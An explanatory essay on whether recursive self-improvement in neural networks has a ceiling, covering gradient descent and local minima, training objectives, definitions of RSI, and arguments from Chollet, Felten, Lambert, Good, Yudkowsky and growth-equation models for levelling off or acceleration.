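# Limits of recursive self-improvement in neural networks, and whether training objectives have a ceiling

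## Objectives, minima and self-improving systems

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence improves artificial intelligence and each improvement helps to produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, but for decades it had no practical counterpart. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, knew of no working example. That has since changed, at least partly. According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its systems by May 2026.

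Neural networks, including Claude and its competitors, get their abilities from training, which adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve some score. This may limit recursive self-improvement. If training is a search for the best score, the search presumably ends somewhere, either at the best score or at a point from which it can find nothing better, and a system that improves itself would end there too. Whether this is right depends on how the search works, and even more on whether AI that improves AI has to keep to the same score.

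### Loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them and, given a stretch of text, can return a probability for each possible next word. Training requires a measure of how far such outputs are from the right ones, called the loss. More generally, the objective is the number that training is meant to lower (a loss) or raise (a reward). The choice between the two matters little because, as *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook D2L, points out, flipping the sign turns one into the other.

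Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write the loss over n training examples as

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ))

Here θ is the full set of parameters, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the output and the answer, such as the squared difference. Every setting of the parameters has a loss, so one can picture F as a landscape with one horizontal direction per parameter and the loss as the height.

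Gradient descent is a way of walking down this landscape. Each step computes the gradient ∇F, that is, the slope of the loss in every parameter's direction, and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ − η∇F(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Running all the training data through the network for every step would take too much computation, so engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random subset of the data, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Both versions are local, meaning they use the slope at the current setting and no information about the loss farther away.

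Low loss on the training data is useful only as a means to low loss on new data, because a network with enough parameters can fit the peculiarities of its training examples and still do badly on others. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) explains that researchers therefore take gradient steps only on the training data, use separate validation data for periodic checks, and sometimes reserve test data for the end. D2L illustrates the gap by plotting two curves over a single parameter, the expected loss over the whole population of data and the average loss on a finite sample from it. The population curve is lowest near 1.1 and the sample curve near 1.0, so even finding the exact minimum on the sample gives a slightly wrong value.

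### A curve with two minima

How far gradient descent can lower the loss depends on the shape of the loss function. A function is convex, like a bowl, if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. On a convex function, any point that no small change improves has the lowest possible value, so small downhill steps do not get stuck at a worse point. The loss of a neural network is in general non-convex, so it can have local minima that are not global minima. A local minimum is a setting of the parameters that no small change improves, though a distant setting may be better. A global minimum is a setting that gives the lowest loss possible for that network on the given data.

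One parameter is enough to show the difference. Take the curve

f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.5x

Its slope is 4x³ − 4x + 0.5, which is zero at three places.

| x | f(x) | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| −1.06 | −1.51 | global minimum |
| 0.13 | 0.03 | top of the hump between the minima |
| 0.93 | −0.52 | local minimum |

Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 2, where the slope is 24.5, with a learning rate of 0.01. The first step moves x to 2 − 0.01 × 24.5 = 1.755, and the next two move it to about 1.60 and 1.50. The steps shrink as the curve flattens, and x settles at 0.93. It never reaches the better minimum because small downhill steps can't cross the hump in between, which is about 0.55 high.

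With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step is ten times as long and lands at −0.45, beyond the hump, and descent then continues to −1.06. The larger step helps here largely by luck, since D2L's *Gradient Descent* gives an example on another curve in which an unrealistically high learning rate leads to a poor local minimum. Still, the result shows that where training ends depends on both the landscape and the search. Random variation between minibatches can also move the parameters out of a shallow minimum.

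With two or more parameters, the loss can also have saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The standard example is x² − y² at the origin, which rises along x and falls along y. A saddle can delay descent, but there is still a way down. According to D2L's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, saddles and uneven curvature affect the training of large networks more than poor local minima do, so the one-parameter curve illustrates the definition but is a bad guide to how often real training gets stuck.

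A poor minimum can explain only part of a network's error. Sun and colleagues divide the error on new data into three parts. Representation error remains even with the best parameters, because the network is too simple for the task. Generalisation error comes from the difference between the training data and new data. Optimisation error is the gap between the loss that training reached and the global minimum. Some of this gap may exist because training stopped too early, so only the part that would remain after unlimited training time is due to a poor minimum.

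### The objectives of a language model

Current language models go through training on two main objectives. In pre-training the objective is next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls this the fundamental training objective of modern language models. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ ln p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

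where p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This quantity is the cross-entropy, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds 0.69 nats to the sum, a token at 1/100 adds 4.6, and a token at probability 1 adds nothing. An average of 2 nats per token means that the model is about as uncertain as someone who has to choose evenly among e² ≈ 7.4 tokens each time. The loss cannot fall below zero, and in practice it cannot reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable and leaves an irreducible loss.

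Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the known next token with a reward. The model writes a whole answer y to a prompt x, some procedure gives the answer a score r(x, y), and training raises the expected score:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses a reward of 1 or 0 for the complete answer. If 1 stands for a correct answer, J is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Other set-ups give a reward at each step. Training on rewards is attractive because it can teach a model what the text does not contain. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) notes that books and web pages mostly leave out the intermediate steps by which someone arrived at a solution. A model rewarded for correct solutions can search for such steps by trial and error.

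Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning (RL) overlap more than their formulas suggest. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) has a model generate answers, discards those with zero reward, and trains the model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* does the reverse, applying RL to ordinary text and using the next segment as the standard for the reward. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report that the later stages of training, often made up of artificial RL tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computation as general pre-training, or more. An argument about the limits of next-token prediction therefore now covers only part of training.

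### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Some disagreements about RSI are about what the term means. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects definitions from six decades, and researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sort current uses by how much they demand. Some writers, including Karpathy and Musk, count any feedback in which models' abilities help make better models. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Nathan Lambert sets a requirement of this kind in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, where models must keep improving on themselves, each generation must bring bigger gains than the last, and friction must not cancel the effect. Favaro and Clark instead emphasise autonomy. They define RSI as an AI system designing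 and developing its own successor without human help, and add that no such system exists yet. Clark has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves the term for an older, narrower sense, in which an AI rewrites the algorithm it runs on and understands what it is rewriting. Present systems don't understand themselves in this way. When they do AI research, they work on networks that are opaque to them, much as human researchers do, and Lermen expects this to give slower feedback than direct self-modification.

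So two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether RSI is under way. Feedback can exist and die out. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and that a programmer applies to its own code, with a gain of perhaps 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid RSI as a technical term and speak of self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where an improvement in research ability adds more to later productivity than the growing difficulty of research takes away, a point that does not correspond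 to any particular level of intelligence.

The broad sense of RSI is the most useful for a question about limits, because it leaves open whether the process speeds up, continues at the same rate or stops.

### Changing the curve

Training lowers the loss on a fixed objective, with fixed data and a fixed network design, while AI research changes these things. On the worked curve, descent from x = 2 stops at 0.93, and more small steps do not lower the loss further. If someone changes the objective by turning +0.5x into −0.5x, the curve becomes its mirror image, with its global minimum at 1.06, and the same descent from x = 2 reaches it. If someone instead changes the design by adding a second parameter y, so that the loss becomes f(x) + y⁴ − y², the slope at x = 0.93, y = 0 is still zero, but the old local minimum is now a saddle, and descent along y lowers the loss by a further 0.25. A minimum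 is specific to an objective, a network and a dataset, so it does not limit what a different network could do.

For Genewein and colleagues, recursive improvement includes AI work on code and designs, on data that later models can reuse, and on the division of labour among many systems. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved through data alone. Its design stayed fixed while it learned from games it played against itself.

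Research may only move the problem up a level, because it is also a search, over designs instead of parameters, and it too needs some measure of success. Yampolskiy notes that the space of possible designs may also have local optima, so a system that never accepts a temporary decline could fail to reach better designs. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define improvement relative to an evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which also changes the criteria for improvement, and find that nearly all the work so far is bounded.

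The objection does not show that the two searches end in the same place. The practical reason, according to Interconnects, is that AI agents are already good at lowering a single test loss, but people do not always find a model with a lower loss more useful, and the best researchers weigh many measures at once. Anthropic's essay reports a similar division in the company's own work, where Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals.

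### Five places for a ceiling

The optimiser could limit self-improvement. Gradient descent might get stuck in a local minimum even though networks with much lower loss exist.

The limit could lie in the objective. A prediction loss has a lower bound and a success rate cannot exceed 1, so even with a perfect optimiser the measured quantity eventually levels off, or saturates. Engineering targets can also saturate. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. A saturated score does not mean that the ability it measures has saturated too, since researchers can write a harder test.

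Self-generated data may also limit improvement. In a closed loop, where a system trains only on its own output, it may gain no new information and accumulate errors. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that such systems can plateau or even get worse, but they also describe ways around this, such as using extra computation to improve the generated data before training and having the system interact with simulated environments. The outcome depends largely on whether the loop receives an outside signal, for example from an experiment or a proof checker.

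Rising research costs could slow progress to a crawl even if improvements never run out, because they may become much harder to find. More capable AI also makes research cheaper, so the outcome depends on whether costs rise faster than AI reduces them. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such bottlenecks would halt progress or only slow it.

Finally, physics limits self-improvement. Yampolskiy lists the speed of light, quantum noise and gravitation among the limits on any computer, whatever its software. Those limits are far off, but others are closer. Making chips and building the power stations to supply them takes time, and some experiments can run only as fast as the chemical reactions in them.

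## The view that self-improvement levels off

People who expect self-improvement to level off mostly accept that AI already helps to build AI, but they doubt that the help compounds, for two reasons. Some hold that a learning system has a built-in ceiling that it cannot pass however long it runs. Hector Zenil's result, for example, is that systems that train on their own output settle at a fixed point when outside data run out. Others think there is no ceiling, but that each gain takes more effort than the last, until improvements no longer do enough to enable further ones. Naam (2026) takes this position in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* and estimates that the present feedback is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

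### How a rising price can become a ceiling

An older calculation by Naam, a futurist and novelist, shows how close the two claims are. In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since √2 is about 70% of 2. But this figure doesn't fit the example, because the team has just built something twice as intelligent as itself, so under the same rule its AI should also be able to build something more intelligent than itself.

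A consistent version of the argument needs a unit of work. Suppose that building a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*² units, a designer of intelligence *a* completes *a* units per year, and the human team has intelligence 1. The team would then need four years to build an AI of intelligence 2. How intelligent a successor that AI can build depends on how much time each project is allowed.

| Project | Intelligence reached, with four years per project | Intelligence reached, if each project runs until it doubles the last | Total years in the doubling case |
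|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 8 | 28 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 16 | 60 |

If each project has a four-year deadline, intelligence approaches 4 but never passes it, because a designer at 4 does sixteen units of work in that time and needs all of them to build another designer at 4. Without the deadline, intelligence has no ceiling, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and intelligence rises by an average of 1 every four years. The same assumption about difficulty therefore produces either a ceiling or steady progress, depending on a deadline that has nothing to do with intelligence. The assumption that work grows with the square of intelligence is a guess. If work grew only in proportion to intelligence, every doubling would take the same time and growth would be exponential.

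Feedback can also fail because a gain is too small to produce the next one. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a manufacturer with costs of $10 million a year who spends $5 million on a process that is 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the investment takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and leaves no savings to invest in another improvement.

### Chollet on environments and bottlenecks

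François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, has made both claims. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with the same total effort available, and each makes the combination of remaining discoveries that has the most impact for that effort. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but an exponential falls by the same proportion each time, and these figures fall by 61% and then by 21%.

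Chollet then imagines an AI that researches AI and faces the same decline. Its nth discovery adds K/fⁿ to its knowledge, where f is greater than 1. The more it knows, the faster it makes the next discovery. But the sum K/f + K/f² + K/f³ + … never exceeds K/(f − 1), so its knowledge levels off, and so does the speed-up. The AI goes on making ever smaller discoveries at a constant pace.

This ceiling follows from the assumption that impact shrinks geometrically. If the nth discovery added K/n instead, gains would still diminish, but the total would have no upper limit. It would reach about 7.5 times K after a thousand discoveries and 14.4 times K after a million. Chollet grants that progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries, and that an AI with exponentially growing resources could sustain linear progress.

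Chollet's better-known essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), relies more on general observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of recursive self-improvement, quotes and answers it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet's premise is that intelligence is always specific to a problem and an environment. He says that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. On this view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else.

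Chollet adds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Civilisation has long improved itself through these, and better brains would be one more contribution. Chollet compares this process with other self-reinforcing systems, such as robots that help make better robots and empires that use their conquests to conquer more. Bottlenecks and opposition build up, so such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top. The closest comparison is science, and Chollet judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, despite far greater resources.

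A weak part of this argument is Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged across all possible problems. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that this average gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, the next toss would still have even odds after a thousand heads in a row. Where patterns exist, a general method can find them. Laplace's rule, for example, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, or 1001/1002 after a thousand heads and no tails.

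Chollet's point about dependence on environment is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything human players had learned about the game. So one system can sometimes outdo the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so a computer can run the whole environment as fast as its chips allow. Chollet's point is stronger where the environment is a laboratory or a market.

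Yudkowsky answers the claim that recursive systems never grow exponentially in practice by pointing out that world output has. This refutes the absolute claim but not the one about rising costs, because the growth drew on ever more workers and machines. The two broadly agree that recent scientific progress has been linear, though Yudkowsky blames the way institutions run science. Neither offers a unit for progress in physics, so it is hard to know what "linear" means.

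### Chess and the choice of scale

Chess does have a unit, the Elo rating point. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent can expect to score 64% of the points in their games. The computer scientist Ed Felten used these ratings in a series of posts in January 2018 for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially, while the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line.

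Felten asks what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a designer's intelligence brought only linear gains in its performance as a designer. The rate of improvement would then grow as the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt = k ln I

Increasing I from a thousand to a million only doubles ln I, so the system would be a thousand times as intelligent but improve itself only twice as fast. Intelligence grows roughly as T log T over a long time T. With k = 1, this formula gives about 6,900 at T = 1,000 and 15,200 at T = 2,000, so doubling the time multiplies intelligence by about 2.2, compared with 2 for linear growth. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has such diminishing returns but admits that nobody can know for sure. He is arguing against Good's claim that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an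 intelligence explosion.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that progress in chess is linear only on the Elo scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Each additional 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.78, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. At the historical rate of about 50 points a year, thirty years of progress adds 1,500 points and multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 5,600.

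Felten had answered an earlier form of this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), arguing that Elo is the more natural scale because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. This is a good reason to rank chess players by Elo, but it doesn't settle which scale suits a machine's ability to design machines. If one instead measures that ability by e to the power of I, much as one converts Elo ratings into odds, T log T becomes T to the power of T, which eventually outgrows every exponential.

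Some conclusions hold on either scale. Ord shows that if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too. The day a program first beats the world champion is also the same whether skill is measured in Elo or in odds. A claim about diminishing returns is therefore clearest when it concerns the time or money needed to reach a particular result.

Chess also has a real ceiling, because no one can play better than perfectly. Felten estimates how far a program is from that ceiling by how often it makes mistakes. A program that chooses a wrong move 1% of the time and makes fifty moves a game will make about one mistake every two games. It plays the other games perfectly, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which puts it no more than 200 rating points below perfect play. Ken Regan's research suggested that perfect play would have a rating of around 3600. The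 best programs were then rated about 3400 to 3500, and Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years. This limit is specific to chess and applies to every player, whether or not it improves itself.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that the idea of a singularity rests on growth assumptions with too little support. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* cites, among other reasons, a finding by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that exponential improvements in hardware bring linear gains in performance. That extends the pattern beyond chess, but Ord's question about the scale applies there too.

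### From the complexity brake to lossy self-improvement

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that AI research faces a "complexity brake," meaning that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. On this argument, people can get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating an equivalent from scratch. It adds that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science.

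Developers of large language models built their systems from scratch and got a long way without a detailed theory of the brain, so the difficulty of neuroscience held AI back less than Allen's argument suggests. The brake could still work if the models themselves become harder to improve, which is how Nathan Lambert uses the idea in Interconnects. He describes lossy self-improvement, in which models become central to the development of their successors, but friction uses up part of each gain, and in retrospect progress looks "more linear than exponential".

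The first friction Lambert discusses is that agents can automate only narrow research, such as lowering a single test loss. In the later stages of training, more than 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. Lambert remembers similar hopes during a PhD from 2017 to 2022 for AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for network designs, but AutoML never changed Lambert's own work.

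Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to direct them. A researcher may get a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share s of the work can go to n workers in parallel and the rest can't, the speed-up is

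S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/n)

With s = 0.9, 30 agents make the work 7.7 times as fast, and 300 agents make it 9.7 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast.

Lambert's remaining friction is organisational. People decide which projects get computing power and money, and will keep doing so as models improve, though Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly.

Anthropic has already run into the second of these problems. Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees have more ideas than the company can pursue. But Amdahl's limit holds only while s stays fixed, and review is becoming automated. In a retrospective test, an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Making agents more capable may also achieve things that adding more of them cannot.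 In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were coordinating their moves online.

Lambert's doubt about new ideas is harder to answer. He suggests that agents may become excellent at incremental improvement without finding the next paradigm. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reply in the Anthropic essay that new paradigms arrive years apart and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up progress for years without being very original, but a shortage of new paradigms could still stop it later.

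### The stalled trend

In their June 2026 essay, Favaro and Clark describe a stall as one of three possible futures. Progress that now looks exponential might turn out to follow an S-curve, flattening as returns to scale diminish. One possible cause is that more data and computing power can't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Getting past that point might require a successor to the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Alternatively, chip factories, power grids or the connections between chips may not expand fast enough, or a sudden shock may cut the supply of computing power or electricity.

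They consider a stall unlikely because every capability that Anthropic can measure has so far followed the same curve, and the curve has not bent. But the lack of a bend is evidence only against a nearby ceiling. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where A is the present level, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate without a ceiling. Growth is only 1% slower than k when A is a hundredth of K, and 10% slower when A is a tenth of K. Rough measurements could easily miss either difference.

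To measure judgement more specifically, the company's researchers took 129 moments at which a person had led a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Judgement has improved, but the gap that could cause a stall may still be large.

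### Evidence against levelling off

The claim that there is a ceiling somewhere is almost impossible to refute, since any amount of progress is compatible with a higher ceiling. It becomes testable when someone names a level or a date. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forecast, predicted that METR's time horizon, then growing about tenfold a year, would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long people need for the task. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still roughly tenfold a year.

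Even an accelerating time horizon would not show that self-improvement compounds. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this measure to speed up anyway, because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should manage several months too.

More direct evidence comes from a METR assessment of Anthropic, also from November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that the company was about to go public and had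 an interest in showing acceleration.

If the estimate is right, it counts against the view that AI assistance has already stopped producing gains. It is less of a problem for Lambert, because if the pace doubled once and then stayed constant, progress would still be linear, only faster. Repeated increases in pace would be much harder to reconcile with lossy self-improvement, particularly if staff and computing power had not grown. One test would be to hold both fixed and record how long AI-assisted research takes to halve the computation needed for a given result, and then to halve it again. It would support Allen and Lambert if each halving took longer than the last, and count against them if each took less time.

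## The view that self-improvement can accelerate

Most people who expect self-improvement to accelerate accept that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but argue that AI can add research labour faster than the difficulty rises.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

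The first step is true by definition, but the later ones need a further premise. Even if every machine could design a better one, intelligence could still level off if the gains shrank geometrically, as in Chollet's model. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise with his "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, so the gains don't shrink. People who expect intelligence to level off dispute the thesis, and it leaves open how long each new design takes.

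### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats Chalmers's thesis as a question about rates of return, namely how much extra ability an AI gains each time it uses its existing abilities to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. In late 2008 he had debated online with the economist Hanson whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson thought not, and the paper was partly an attempt to put such disagreements into a form that evidence could settle.

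The paper's example is a nuclear reactor. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations in both cases (ln 2 / 0.0006), so the difference is entirely due to how long a generation lasts.

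Yudkowsky describes what different values of k would mean for AI. If k is well below 1, the feedback dies out. Suppose an AI invests w units of thought in improving itself and gets back only the natural logarithm of w. An investment of 1,000 units returns 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds leave it unchanged to three decimal places. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single system gets far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If k is well above 1, a system that needs no new chip factories for its next improvements could get far ahead before anyone reacted.

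Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to accelerate, partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not require exponentially more selection. Yudkowsky admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", and the amount of selection an improvement required may have little to do with the amount of engineering it would require. The better argument is that people have compounded the gains from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in its own equivalents of brain size and neuron speed. That would give AI a form of feedback that civilisation has never had, although the argument doesn't show how strong the feedback would be.

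### A workforce that builds its own successors

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent version of the argument, with a company's research staff in place of the single self-improving machine. Its 22 contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In this version, better AI systems take over more research tasks and do them faster, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again.

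The first increase in the research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need about as much computing power to run as present systems do.

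Going from thousands of researchers to millions would speed up research once, but for progress to keep accelerating, the workforce has to keep growing. Hardware can't provide that growth quickly because new chips and data centres take years to build, so the argument focuses on software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the case where the amount of hardware stays constant from the day AI can do all AI research. Better algorithms would still let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Earlier technologies had similar feedback, since better chips run better chip-design tools, but people still did most of the designing. In AI research, each software advance speeds up a growing share of the work.

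### The growth equation

Whether such a workforce outruns the growing difficulty of research depends on two quantities. The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology (AI software), L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so the equation already includes the sceptics' main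 point.

Now let AI supply all the labour. The amount of research labour is then the stock of compute C multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = kA^p, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β

Since C is constant, k is too. Ord's 2026 paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent p, while Chan and colleagues use r for something else.

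The proportional growth rate is now kA^(p−1), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows the first three doublings when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| p | A after t years | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | never |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | never |
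| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | never |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | after 2 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | after 1 year |

When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Chan and colleagues describe this as progress that fades, but the progress never stops. At p = 0.5, the amount added each year grows, although it is a shrinking percentage of the total. The earlier example, in which the work needed to build a mind is proportional to the square of its intelligence, behaves like p = 0. At p = 1, the additional labour exactly offsets the additional difficulty, and growth is exponential. Above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

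Chan and colleagues state the same threshold as r above 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort. The two conditions are equivalent because

p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1)

and β is positive. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 2 and p = 1.5. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is again 2 but p is only 1.25.

To see how fast software progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues assume λ − β = 0.39, based on highly uncertain historical estimates. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and software would then be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. Under the same equation, software would become infinite about two months later, at 19 months, so the equation must stop being realistic before then.

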